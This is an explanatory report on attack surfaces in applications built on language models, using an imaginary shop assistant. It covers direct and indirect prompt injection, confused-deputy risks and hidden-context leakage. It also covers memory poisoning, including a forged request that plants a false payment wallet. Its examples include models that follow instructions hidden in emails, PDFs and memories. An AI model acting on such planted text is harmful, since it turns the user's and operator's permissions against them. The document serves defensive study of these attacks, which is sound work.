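# Layered attack surfaces in applications built on large language models

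## How an application built on a language model works

A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce a likely continuation of the text it is given. Companies mostly sell it as a component of another product, such as a customer-service assistant, an email client that drafts replies, a coding tool, or a browser that fills in forms. In each of these products, the model produces text, and ordinary software around it fetches documents, queries databases, sends messages, and sometimes moves money.

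The attack surface of an application built on a language model is every point where an outsider can influence the application or extract something from it. Much of that surface lies outside the model. In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Natanzi and Tang (2026) trace the risk to how data, instructions and permissions flow through the whole application. They point out that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot but dangerous in an application that can write to a database. A security analysis therefore has to begin by identifying the application's parts, who supplies the text that reaches each one, and what each has permission to do.

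### The parts

An imaginary online shop has a support assistant on its website. The assistant can look up orders, search the shop's help pages, read emails that customers send to the support address, and issue refunds.

The customer sees only the interface, a chat window in the browser with a web server behind it. The program code, ordinary software that the shop's developers wrote, runs behind the server. It selects what to send to the model and acts on what comes back. The model can reach anything the shop owns only through this code.

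The code builds each question to the model from a prompt template, which is text written by the developers with gaps for the details of each request. The template includes the system prompt, the developers' standing instructions, which the customer does not normally see. The code fills some gaps through retrieval, a search of stored documents. Many applications run this search on a vector database, which stores each passage as a list of numbers representing its meaning, so the code can find relevant passages even when they share no words with the question. The code fills other gaps from memory, the notes an application keeps between conversations.

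The model usually runs on another company's computers. The shop's code reaches this model service over the internet and identifies itself with a secret key. The application also has tools, which are functions in the shop's code. Each tool has a description that lets the model request it, and most have a credential (a password, key or token) that gives the function access to another system. A plugin or integration that opens up another service in this way, such as a mailbox, is called a connector. Some of the shop's four tools would be much more valuable to a thief than others. The refund tool holds a credential that can move money, while the help-page search needs no credential.

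*The AI Attack Surface Map v1.0* (2023), published a couple of months after the release of GPT-4, was an early inventory of this kind. It listed assistants, agents, tools, models and storage, but left out prompts on the view that they are the attacker's path rather than a component. For the shop, such an inventory would miss a possible source of flaws, because the shop's developers write the prompt template and can make mistakes in it as they can in any other code.

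### One request, step by step

Suppose a customer named Dana writes in the chat window that her kettle arrived with a cracked lid, that she emailed a photo last week, and that she wants a refund.

Dana's browser sends her message to the web server with a session token, which proves that she has logged in. The server's code checks the token and finds her customer number. Dana wrote the data used in this step, and the permissions are also hers.

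The program code now fills in the prompt template. It inserts the standing instructions and the descriptions of the four tools, all of which the developers wrote. It then uses the application's own database account to read a note from memory saying that Dana prefers short answers, which the model wrote after an earlier conversation. Dana's new message goes at the end. The code sends the completed prompt to the model service under the shop's key, so the provider receives a request from the shop, in which Dana does not appear as a user with her own rights.

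Before answering, the model returns a tool call, a structured request that names the order-lookup tool and gives Dana's order number. The program code checks that the request has the right form, then runs the query through the assistant's service account. That account can read every customer's orders because the assistant has to serve every customer. The returned record comes from the shop's own systems, except for a delivery note that Dana typed at checkout.

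The code adds the record to the text it has already sent and calls the model again. PortSwigger's *Web LLM attacks*, a training guide from a maker of security-testing software, describes this loop as a common design in which the model returns the arguments for a function, and the application runs the function and sends the result back to the model as a new message. For Dana, the loop runs twice more before any money moves. One tool call fetches the returns policy, which the shop's staff wrote and anyone may read. Another opens the support mailbox with the mailbox's credential and finds Dana's email. Dana wrote that email, but anyone who knows the address could have sent a message to the same mailbox.

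In the fourth tool call, the model requests a refund and writes the data, an order number and an amount. The program code passes them to the payment company using the shop's merchant credential, and the payment company's code sends the money. The model then writes a reply, the web server places it in the page, and Dana's browser displays it. The program code also saves a line about the kettle to memory.

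Dana saw one question and one answer, but between them the code called the model five times and ran four tools. PortSwigger notes that users of such designs may not know these calls are happening. After the first step, nothing ran with Dana's permissions. The order lookup used an account belonging to the shop, and only the wording of the tool call limited the query to her order.

A different design would enforce Dana's own permissions. *LLMs in Applications*, by the security testing firm Include Security, uses a similar support chatbot as its example and recommends that the model produce only the action and its parameters. The user's token travels in a separate part of the request, which the model cannot read or alter, and the receiving system uses the token to decide whether to allow the action. The order database would then refuse to return another customer's record, whatever the model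 wrote. Refunds are harder to handle this way because Dana has no right to issue one to herself, so someone has to write code that checks the price, the date and whether the shop has already paid the refund.

### Instructions and data in one context window

By the fifth call, the model has text from Dana, the developers, the help-page staff, the order system and the model itself. All of it is in the context window, the single sequence of text (and sometimes images or audio) that the model reads before it answers. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) describes the material in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* as "glued together into a sequence of tokens". Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model processes.

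This arrangement makes prompt injection possible. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces many weaknesses in these applications to the model receiving data and instructions through the same channel, and it distinguishes two forms of the attack. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types text meant to make the model depart from the developer's instructions. For example, a customer might try to talk the shop's assistant into a refund that is against the shop's rules. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places such text in content that the application will fetch, and the user is the victim. A stranger could do this to the shop by emailing the support address, without opening the chat window. Natanzi and Tang separate both forms from jailbreaking, which usually means getting a model to break its safety policies. An attacker can use prompt injection to jailbreak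 a model, but also to steal data or misuse a tool.

To keep the sources apart, model services label which passages in the sequence come from the developer, the user or a tool. They also train models to rank these sources, so that a model can use a tool's output in its answer without following instructions contained in it. But the model has to learn to follow the labels, and it learns this imperfectly. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025) traces the difficulty to how models generate text. A model predicts the next token from all the text so far, and nothing in that operation treats an instruction differently from data.

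In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how much role labels affect the way several models process text. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each label and trained a simple classifier to recognise the label from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only what the label contributed. When they applied it to text whose style and label disagreed, style largely outweighed the label. In one model, text in the style of a user registered as user text at 99.7% under its proper label and still at 87.6% when labelled as tool output. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where the classifier measured the least role confusion and 70% where it measured the most.

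Models can resist some planted commands. In one of the same team's tests, which hid ordinary injections in a web page, all but one of the models followed them at most 2% of the time. Ye and colleagues think the models mostly recognise attacks that resemble ones from training, and doubt that they resist by identifying where the text came from. If they are right, the protection should weaken as the wording becomes less familiar.

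*The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes a harmless trial from November 2026 in which the assistants Claude and Codex received an algebra quiz as a PDF file. One version contained a sixth problem that was invisible on the page but present in the text that software extracts from the file. Both assistants noticed something odd about the document and solved the extra problem anyway. The trial shows that a document's content can enlarge the task with nothing on the page to alert the person who set it. It is weak evidence about serious attacks, because an assistant that solves an unrequested problem might still refuse to make an unrequested payment.

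Some researchers want to build the missing distinction between instructions and data into the model. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) proposed a formal measure of this separation, which other areas of computer science treat as a basic safety feature. *ASIDE* (2025) changes the model's architecture to improve the separation. An ordinary model converts a token into the same list of numbers whether it belongs to an instruction or to data. ASIDE rotates the numbers for data tokens to mark them as data, and the altered models separated the two better even without special safety training.

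Someone still has to decide which text such a model should treat as data, and in the shop that is not always clear. Dana's email contains a request, and the assistant reads the mailbox because customers write there to ask for things. The assistant would be nearly useless if nothing in an email could influence its actions. The shop needs it to handle Dana's request within limits that the sender cannot change.

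### Trust boundaries, sinks and the confused deputy

Security engineers mark such limits with trust boundaries. A trust boundary is a line in a system across which data or requests need checking before anything relies on them. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* describes it as a division between areas with different levels of trust, where calls often need authentication and authorisation and where incoming data may need validation or outright blocking. In the shop's assistant the boundaries fall in these places:

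| Boundary | What crosses it | What needs checking |
|---|---|---|
| Browser to web server | The customer's message and session token | Whether the token is valid, and whose it is |
| Mailbox, order notes and help pages to context window | Text by customers, strangers and staff | Who wrote it, and how far it may influence an action |
| Memory to context window | Notes from earlier conversations | Whose words the notes derive from |
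| Shop to model service | The whole context window | Which customer data may leave the shop |
| Model to program code | Tool calls | Whether this customer may have this action carried out |
| Model to browser | The reply | Whether the browser will display it as text or run part of it as code |

The model appears on both sides of the table. Include Security calls it a "two-way trust boundary" because hostile text may go in, so the application has to distrust what comes out. Hostile text does harm when it reaches a sink, a place where data takes effect, such as the shop's order query, the refund request or the page in Dana's browser. An injected email that has only produced an odd sentence in the context window has not yet done any harm.

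Boundaries can also become more serious without anyone changing them. *Trust Boundaries in Software Systems*, an essay on the computer scientist John Regehr's blog, attributes many security problems to this kind of drift and gives email as an example of a system that wasn't designed for security. The shop's support mailbox has drifted in the same way. For years only employees read it, and a strange message took up a minute of their time. Once the assistant reads the mailbox, the same message reaches software that can issue refunds.

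The problem that may follow is called a confused deputy, a term that predates language models. Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler (a program that turns source code into a form a computer can run) at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. It also let users name a file to receive debugging output. The company's billing records were in the same directory, and a user gave the name of the billing file. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the records because the compiler had permission to write there.

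A confused deputy is a program that an outsider induces to use its legitimate permissions on the outsider's behalf. Hardy insists that the compiler's code for writing output was correct when written and became wrong only when the company granted the extra permission. The compiler held authority from both its user and its owner, and could not indicate which authority it was using for a given file. His remedy was for the user to pass the file's identity and the right to write to it as a single object. The shop's assistant is in the same position as the compiler because it acts on Dana's request and also holds the shop's credentials. But David C argues that Hardy's kind of repair is not available for the model itself, which he calls "inherently confusable", and that designers should instead limit the effects a confused model can have.

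### From chatbots to agents

Prompt injection got its name in September 2022. Riley Goodside had published examples in which text submitted to the model GPT-3 for translation overrode the instruction to translate it, and *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) proposed the term by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Within days, members of the public were using the technique on a recruitment company's Twitter bot. These early attackers wrote to the model directly. The following year, *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications built with GPT-4. It showed that text invisible to a person reading a web page could steer the assistant in the browser's sidebar. ChatGPT plugins and Auto-GPT, an early autonomous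 assistant, were arriving at about the same time. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* explains that early systems held a conversation between one user and one AI, whereas a conversation now may include content from many sources. Many products have since become agents, applications in which the model chooses a series of tool calls to complete a task, as the shop's assistant did for Dana. OpenAI released an agent inside its Atlas browser in October 2025, and by December the company was saying that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) added that the most effective real attacks had come to resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people, more than simple commands to ignore earlier instructions.

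## User input and outside content

The shop's assistant reads text from outsiders in the chat window, the support mailbox and the delivery notes customers type at checkout. Most applications read from more places. The table lists the common ones, who can write to each, and how much of the text a user is likely to see before the model reads it.

| Route | Who can write to it | What the user sees |
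|---|---|---|
| Chat box | Anyone who can open the application | Everything, though people paste in text they have only skimmed |
| Web pages | The site's operator, and often commenters, sellers and advertisers | The displayed page at most, and often nothing when an agent does the browsing |
| Email | Anyone who knows the address | The message as the mail program displays it, if the user opens it first |
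| Calendar invitations | Anyone whose invitations the calendar accepts | Usually the title and time, and the description only on opening the entry |
| Shared documents | The original author and everyone with editing rights | The displayed pages, without any hidden text |
| Support forms and product reviews | Any customer, and sometimes any visitor | Staff may read the entry, but the user whose question later retrieves it usually does not |
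| Code repositories | The maintainers, and on public projects anyone who comments or proposes a change | Every file is open to inspection, but few developers read them all |
| Tool results | Whoever controls the data behind the tool, including other agents | Usually nothing, because the result goes straight to the model |
| Images and audio | Whoever made or altered the file | The picture or sound, which may carry instructions that people do not notice |

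An attacker can use most of these routes without breaking into anything. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) considers an attacker who uses the ordinary form to submit a product review or support ticket, which the application then adds to the documents it searches. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) includes comments on proposed code changes, as well as malware samples that a security analyst knows are hostile but has to give to the model for examination.

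Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that security schemes generally treat the user's own input as trusted. That assumption fails if someone tricks the user into pasting in untrusted text.

The same words can be harmless or hostile depending on who wrote them. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, give the example of an email asking for details of a company's planned share offering. Such an email may be a normal request if a colleague sent it, but an attempted theft if an outsider did. Some systems therefore label internal senders as trusted and restrict what text from anyone else can make the system do. Those restrictions don't stop a dishonest employee or an outsider who has taken over an employee's account.

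### Text that people do not see

A person reviewing a document may not see everything the model receives. Web pages contain comments and metadata that browsers do not display, and documents can contain text in the same colour as the background. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) also describes characters that models can interpret but many programs do not show, and instructions encoded in images and sound recordings. A filter that reads only text does not inspect images or sound. Showing the hidden material to a reviewer solves only part of the problem, as Chang and colleagues note, because the reviewer may not understand it. It may be in a language or an encoding that the model can read but the reviewer cannot.

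Most instructions planted on the public web are hidden from human readers. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two other sources for text addressed to AI systems. Their paper, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, reports about 15,400 confirmed instances on 11,700 pages. About 70% were in parts of a page that browsers never display. Site operators wrote 78.4% of the instances. Another 20.1% were in material that others had placed on a site, such as job postings, and 1.4% were in user comments.

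Many of the site operators who planted this text wanted to stop AI companies from reusing their content, expose automated visitors, or make a scraper's output useless. Only 13 instances contained requests for secrets or hidden instructions. But the search relied on a list of 3,963 known phrases, so it would have missed planted text in unfamiliar wording, which a careful attacker would use.

### Why the indirect route changes the threat

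A direct attacker usually has to log in to the shop, while someone who emails the support address needs no account there.

The indirect route also lets an attacker use someone else's permissions. Suppose a personal assistant can read its owner's mailbox and files and send messages. The owner asks for a summary of the morning's email, which includes a message from a stranger. If the model follows instructions in that message, the resulting tool calls run with the owner's permissions. The stranger needs no password, and the mail server receives requests from a legitimate account. A check on the owner's message would find only a harmless request for a summary.

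A single text planted in a help article or on a popular web page also reaches every user whose application retrieves that page, with no extra effort from the attacker, whereas a direct attacker has to hold each conversation separately.

Natanzi and Tang distinguish an attacker who can send prompts and see the answers from one who controls only content that an application may retrieve later. The second attacker has less control, because the application may never fetch the planted text and the attacker may never learn whether it worked. This matters less when the target is a product anyone can buy, because the attacker can practise on a private account first.

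### The comparison with SQL injection

Security engineers already know a similar problem, called SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to query most databases. Suppose the shop's website looks up orders by surname, and its code builds each SQL query by pasting in whatever the customer types. The database receives a single string and has to parse which parts are commands and which part is the surname. A customer who knows SQL can type a "surname" that the database reads partly as a command.

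A parameterised query prevents SQL injection by sending the query and the surname separately. The code first sends the database the query with a placeholder for the surname. The database parses this text, which fixes the query's structure, and only then receives the surname. It compares the surname with those on file but doesn't parse it as SQL, so a surname full of SQL commands matches no customer and has no other effect.

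Narisetty and colleagues place SQL injection in a family of old flaws that let attackers pass off data as instructions. Buffer overflows did this in a computer's memory, and cross-site scripting does it in web pages. Engineers contained each of these flaws mainly by changing how the system handles data, and recognising malicious input helped much less. Prompt injection belongs to the same family, but natural language lacks the formal grammar that lets a parser separate code from data in SQL.

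An equivalent for the shop would be a prompt template with a slot for Dana's email and a guarantee that the model could never treat text in the slot as an instruction. Role labels provide the slot but not the guarantee, because the model processes the label and the email in the same computation.

Even with better labels, an agent would still have to work out from the user's request whether to follow instructions in a document. Chang and colleagues describe a document containing a sentence that tells the reader to send a finished report to a certain address. If the user asks for a summary, that sentence is part of what the agent should summarise. If the user has told the agent to do what the document says, sending the report is part of the job. A programmer decides once which part of an SQL query is code, whereas an assistant's user can change which text counts as instructions with every request,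 using ordinary language.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) proves a limit on how reliably any detector can tell from a model's internal numbers whether a piece of text came from a trusted source. When trusted and untrusted sources are equally likely, the lowest possible error rate is ½(1 − TV). TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when both sources produce the same distribution of numbers and 1 when the two distributions never overlap. At a TV of 0.98, the best possible detector is still wrong 1% of the time.

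Instructions and emails are certain to overlap at the level of single words, because both contain words such as "the", which the model initially represents with the same numbers in either case. Pant and colleagues assume that the richer representations deeper in the network also overlap, and this part of the proof depends on that assumption. They then argue that no finite amount of training can ensure that a model makes the same decision (to refuse, call a tool or write to memory) for every way of encoding the same content.

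The theorem shows that perfection cannot be guaranteed, but it does not estimate how often a real model will fail. Consistency of this kind does not make a model safe, because a model that followed every planted instruction, however encoded, would be perfectly consistent. The theorem does not apply to designs that process trusted and untrusted text separately, or that use a program outside the model to authorise tool calls.

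David C of the UK National Cyber Security Centre has a more practical objection to the SQL analogy. He reports that many security professionals with web application experience assume prompt injection is conceptually similar to SQL injection, and he calls the comparison dangerous because it can undermine their defences. SQL injection peaked around 2010, after developers had built databases into many websites without protecting them. It took a decade of breaches to bring in better defaults, and the attack is now rare. He fears that generative AI will go through a similar wave of breaches, and he thinks there is a good chance that nobody will find a fix as complete as the parameterised query. He therefore advises against using a language model where a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

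Brodt and colleagues object to the analogy for a different reason: they argue that it understates the damage. They compare SQL injection, prompt injection, script injection (planting code that a language interpreter runs) and operating-system command injection on ten properties. All four have the same root cause, a failure to separate instructions from data. The older attacks use formal languages and arrive as text, while prompt injection uses natural language and can also arrive as an image or a sound. A database engine executes an injected SQL command, an interpreter executes a script, a command shell executes an operating-system command, and the model carries out an injected prompt. The older attacks are also deterministic, so the same input has the same effect each time, but a prompt injection may fail on one attempt and work on the next. A developer can therefore learn little from a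 single failed attempt.

The last properties Brodt and colleagues compare are where the attack runs and how far the harm extends. They describe SQL injection as running in the database and corrupting or stealing the data stored there. Prompt injection runs in the application and can reach whatever the application's permissions and connected services allow. An attacker may be able to spy on the user, steal data and, if an agent can use a command line, run code. On these points, they find prompt injection closer to script injection than to SQL injection. Their comparison slightly understates the reach of SQL injection, though, since David C notes that it can sometimes let an attacker run code on the database server.

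The analogy is still right about the cause. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) puts prompt injection in the same category as SQL injection, cross-site scripting and the confused deputy. It adds that earlier surveys of web security generally assumed deterministic processing and clear trust boundaries, and that an application built on a language model often has neither.

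### Training models to rank instructions

One reply is that a model does not need a grammar if training can teach it which source to follow. In April 2024, OpenAI researchers proposed a ranking of sources called the instruction hierarchy. They trained models to judge whether a lower-level instruction fits or conflicts with higher-level ones. As Willison (2024) noted at the time, they decided against having models refuse every instruction in untrusted text, because some of those instructions are harmless.

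*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe et al., 2026) gives OpenAI's current order of priority as system, developer, user, tool. "System" here means the model provider's own rules, and "tool" covers whatever a tool call returns. The system rules first remove every response they forbid. Each lower source in turn may narrow the remaining set, but the model ignores its instructions if they would leave no acceptable response. In the shop, Dana can ask for an answer in French because that is compatible with the developers' rules, but she cannot obtain a refund that those rules forbid.

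Guo and colleagues taught GPT-5-Mini this order using reinforcement learning. In this method, a model produces responses and training favours the ones that score well. Each exercise paired a simple high-priority rule, such as always including a particular word, with a short program that checked whether the response followed it. A second model wrote conflicting low-priority messages and revised them based on what had worked. Average robustness over 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. When 127 paid testers attacked the models, refining their attempts as they went, they succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one. Adding a second check on the output reduced this to 7.1%. The trained model did slightly worse on measures of chat quality.

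*Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) used another training method, teaching models to reason about which instruction takes priority before they answer. This improved their performance by about 20 percentage points when instructions conflicted.

Models vary widely in how well they resist conflicting instructions from users and outside content. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations. On average, models followed the system's instructions over a conflicting user's 84.6% of the time, and kept to the user's task despite conflicting text in a tool result 69.6% of the time. That text appeared in emails, calendar entries, files, web pages, product descriptions and support tickets. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted it in every case, while Qwen 3 235B resisted it in 5.4% of cases. A detailed warning about untrusted tool results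 raised Grok 4.20's resistance rate from 31.0% to 88.9% but left Qwen's almost unchanged.

Part of the weakness may lie in the ranking rule itself, which settles conflicts between instructions, but a planted instruction can ask for something that nobody has forbidden. Read literally, the rule in *IH-Challenge* would let an email add a sentence to the assistant's summary, because many acceptable responses contain that sentence. The hidden algebra problem in Howard's trial was an addition of this kind. McCauley and colleagues apply a stricter standard, under which a tool result can supply information but has no authority to issue new instructions. By that standard, models resisted planted requests to close other support tickets 94.0% of the time, but requests to append text to a reply only 46.2% of the time.

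The ranking also applies to channels, and an author can be more or less trustworthy than the channel they use. Dana's email and a stranger's email both reach the model through the mailbox tool, so they have the same rank, although the shop wants to act on only one of them.

Training can also teach something other than the intended ranking. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) observed cases in which models inverted the order and gave tool results too much weight. It suggests that models learn this because search results and program outputs are usually more accurate than the user during training. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) found that defensive training can teach models shortcuts that make them refuse harmless requests. Both findings fit Ye and colleagues' evidence that models judge the source of text largely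 by its style.

A high score against a fixed set of attacks therefore doesn't guarantee that a defence will hold against someone who keeps trying. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attackers got past several defences that developers had trained into models. For Claude Opus 4.5 working as a coding agent, Narisetty and colleagues cite an attack success rate of 4.7% with one attempt and 63.0% with a hundred. An outsider who can send the shop one email can usually send a hundred. OpenAI, which originated the ranking, has described deterministic security guarantees as "challenging", according to The Decoder.

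## Prompt templates, hidden instructions and stored memory

Besides emails and chat messages, the shop's assistant reads a lot of text that Dana never sees. The program builds this text from the prompt template each time it calls the model.

A prompt template has named placeholders for values such as the date, the user's customer number and notes from memory. The application's code replaces each placeholder with its value. Role labels separate some passages of the resulting prompt, but nothing within a passage shows which words a developer wrote and which came from a database.

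Developers choose both the wording of a template and the role each gap belongs to. If notes about Dana fill a gap in the system prompt, the model receives them labelled as the developers' own words, and a model trained to rank its sources will rank them above anything Dana types. Developers can easily miss this mistake because the assistant works well as long as the notes are harmless.

### What the hidden context contains

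Hidden context is everything the application puts in the context window without intending the user to see it. In August, the non-profit security organisation OWASP (2026) published its latest list of the ten main risks in LLM applications, which includes the exposure of hidden context. A summary by SC Media, produced with OWASP's AI security project, lists system prompts, developer instructions, policy information and tool schemas as examples of hidden context. A tool schema is a structured description of a tool's name, purpose and parameters. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) adds policy text that the application retrieves from documents and configuration stores.

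For the shop, that means the refund rules, four tool schemas, the returns policy and the raw record of Dana's order. Some applications also include information the model doesn't need, such as a database password, a server's internal address, or the secret key for another company's service.

Prompt templates, hidden instructions and stored memory can all appear in an answer, because the model draws on its whole context window when it writes one. Developers can train or instruct a model not to reveal its instructions, but the previous version of OWASP's entry on the subject, *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, warns that neither is guaranteed to work. It adds that an attacker who never sees the exact wording can still work out many of the rules by using the application and watching what it refuses.

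### What an attacker gains from a leak

A leaked key is the simplest case, because the thief can use it without going through the model or the application until someone cancels it.

Other leaks help an attacker plan an attack. OWASP's 2025 entry mentions a prompt that reveals which type of database a tool uses, which helps an attacker choose a form of SQL injection. It also describes a bank's chatbot whose prompt limits transactions to $5,000 a day and loans to $10,000, so a customer who reads it knows which rules to try to get around.

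But according to the same entry, the disclosure is not the real risk, as the bank example shows. If the bank's payment system enforces the daily limit, a customer who reads the prompt learns something the bank could have published. If only the prompt enforces it, a customer may talk the model into a larger transfer without ever seeing the rule. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) reports that a list of permitted addresses written into the prompt did not stop planted text from steering one of the seven models tested. A rough test for any prompt is whether publishing it would let anyone do something they cannot already do.

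Some prompts fail that test even though they contain nothing that looks like a password. SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM* describes a scenario in which a support chatbot is prompted to send customers with a certain tier code to a premium service. The code works as a password, but the application includes it in every conversation, so an attacker can extract it and pose as a premium customer.

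Tool schemas are harder to reconcile with the view that disclosure alone does little harm. SecureFlag describes an attacker who extracts them without obtaining a credential or breaking a policy, but learns the tools' names and parameters. Someone emailing the shop would otherwise have to guess that a refund tool exists. The flaw that lets an email trigger a refund is separate from the leak, and fixing it would make the schema nearly useless to an attacker. Until then, the leak saves attackers a lot of guesswork, especially those who plant content for the assistant to read and rarely see its replies.

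In 2026, OWASP renamed its "system prompt leakage" entry "hidden context exposure". The old name suggested that a developer had one text to protect. According to Invicti, the new entry covers anything hidden in the context window and treats exposure as something that makes other risks worse. An attacker who knows the application's rules can make prompt injection more precise, and one who knows its tools can see which excessive permissions are worth abusing. Severity ranges from informational, for a leak that reveals nothing useful, to critical, for one that leads to large-scale data theft or to running code on the application's systems. The broader category ranks eighth, one place lower than the old one.

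OWASP's advice has hardly changed. In the 2025 entry, it already told developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret and to keep credentials in systems the model does not directly access. The shop's refund tool follows this advice, because the merchant credential never enters the context window. SecureFlag also recommends showing the model only the tools the current task needs and leaving hints about roles and permissions out of the tool descriptions.

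### Memory as a delayed entry point

The hidden context also includes the note saying that Dana prefers short answers. The model, rather than a developer, wrote this note after a conversation in which it may also have read emails and web pages. Text from an outsider can therefore enter the hidden context in one conversation and affect another weeks later.

*MemoryDojo*'s formal description makes the delay easy to follow. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a set of standard tests for attacks on agents' memory, describes the process with two equations. After session t, the agent updates its memory:

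M_t = U(M_{t−1}, τ_t)

M is the content of the memory, τ_t is the record of what happened in the session, including tool results, and U is whatever procedure the product uses to extract and merge notes. Before a session, the agent reads from the memory that the previous one left behind:

c_t = ρ(M_{t−1}, x_t)

Here x_t is the user's request, ρ is the retrieval procedure and c_t is the remembered text that goes into the context window.

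Suppose an attacker plants text in one tool result in session 5. That result is part of τ_5, so U may copy some of it into M_5, and ρ may bring it back in session 6 or any later session. In *MemoryDojo*'s setup, the attacker changes only that result and leaves the system prompt, the user's requests, the memory software and all later tool results as they were. If the planted text influences the agent in session 6, the agent's own words from that session go into τ_6, and the memory may end up with several versions of the same falsehood. Deleting the planted text at its source would not remove them.

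For such an attack to work, the assistant has to save the false memory, retrieve it later, and act on it. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) examined all three steps. It used documents, web pages and code repositories to make assistants store invented facts about the user. GPT-5.5 saved the planted memory up to 99.8% of the time and Kimi-K2.6 up to 95%, but these figures cover only the first step. As a hypothetical example, if an assistant saved nearly every false memory, retrieved half of them and acted on 40% of those, about one attempt in five would succeed.

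*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identified four channels through which agents write to memory and nine structural weaknesses that leave those channels open to attack. Agents designed to save and retrieve more were easier to exploit, which suggests that the features that make memory useful also make it vulnerable. Existing defences against prompt injection did not cover these attacks. One likely reason is that a poisoned memory does not have to contain an instruction. A filter that looks for commands is likely to miss a false statement that a supplier has changed its bank details.

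### Planted documents and saved memories

Planted text can last in two ways, which Brodt and colleagues separate in the persistence stage of their seven-stage model of attacks.

In the first kind, called retrieval-dependent persistence, the text stays in a document, email or calendar entry and returns only when the application fetches that item. A poisoned help article about kettles can sit unnoticed for months, then affect every customer who asks about kettles and no one else. SC Media notes that weaknesses in the search software's vector databases can also let attackers poison search results. If several companies share such a system, one may be able to infer things about another's documents, even with login controls in place.

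The second is retrieval-independent persistence, in which the attacker gets text into the application's long-term memory, such as the "memories" in ChatGPT or the "saved information" in Gemini. The text then enters every later session on that account, whatever the user asks about, though it may affect no other account. In an October 2024 demonstration that Brodt and colleagues describe, a researcher stored an instruction in ChatGPT's memory that made it keep checking a web page for new instructions. The attacker could then change what the assistant did without planting anything again.

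Brodt and colleagues catalogued 36 attacks and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. By their classification, nine used the retrieval-dependent kind and six used long-term memory. They describe reactivation as probabilistic in the first case and guaranteed in the second. "Guaranteed" is a little too strong, because while some products load every saved memory into every session, others search for relevant ones, as *MemoryDojo*'s ρ allows. Even when a memory enters the context window, the model may ignore it.

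Clean-up also differs. The shop can protect every customer by deleting a poisoned help article once, but someone has to find a false memory in each affected account, and that is usually the user, who has no reason to look for it.

### A forged request that writes a false memory

An attacker may be able to write the false memory directly, without getting the model to save it. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a scenario in which the attacker does this by exploiting cross-site request forgery, an old flaw in websites.

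The flaw comes from the way browsers handle logins. After a user logs in to a site, the browser stores a session cookie and attaches it to later requests to that site. It may do so even when a page on another site triggered the request. A server that checks only the cookie will accept a forged request as the user's own. Sites usually protect against this by requiring an unpredictable value that only their own pages contain, so that a request from elsewhere fails.

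In the scenario, a user is logged in to an AI browser or assistant that keeps its memories on a server, and the server has a web address for saving new ones. When the user visits a malicious page, the page makes the browser send a request to that address with the user's cookie attached. The server then saves a false memory that a digital wallet belonging to the attacker is the institution's verified payment address. When the user asks for payment instructions in a later session, the assistant retrieves the memory and the model presents the attacker's wallet as the place to send the money.

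The server accepted a request because it carried a valid cookie, and the assistant later relied on a statement because it was in memory. Both the request and the statement should have been checked. The model read nothing hostile during the attack, so a filter on incoming prompts would have had nothing to inspect. An ordinary forged request usually does its damage at once, for example by changing an email address, so the user has some chance of connecting the damage with the page they just visited. In this attack, the damage may come weeks after the visit.

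Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian constructed this scenario by analogy with documented attacks and did not test it. The browser-security company LayerX had already reported a very similar attack on ChatGPT in October 2025, in which a forged request could plant instructions in ChatGPT's memory. In LayerX's demonstration, a user later asked for code, and ChatGPT added lines that fetched a program from the attacker's server. ChatGPT showed a warning about the code, but LayerX considered the warning easy to miss. The memory belonged to the account, so the planted instructions also applied when the user switched browsers or computers. LayerX reported the flaw to OpenAI and withheld the technical details, so outsiders cannot check how the request got past ChatGPT's protections.

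Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend treating a write to memory as seriously as any other change to an account, with the standard protections against forged requests and a confirmation from the user when the memory could have serious effects. They also recommend that the application record where each memory came from, identify which ones a user approved, and prevent any memory from overriding a rule about payments or tools. With these precautions, the false wallet address might still reach the context window, but it could not determine where the money goes.

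### Memory poisoning in 2026

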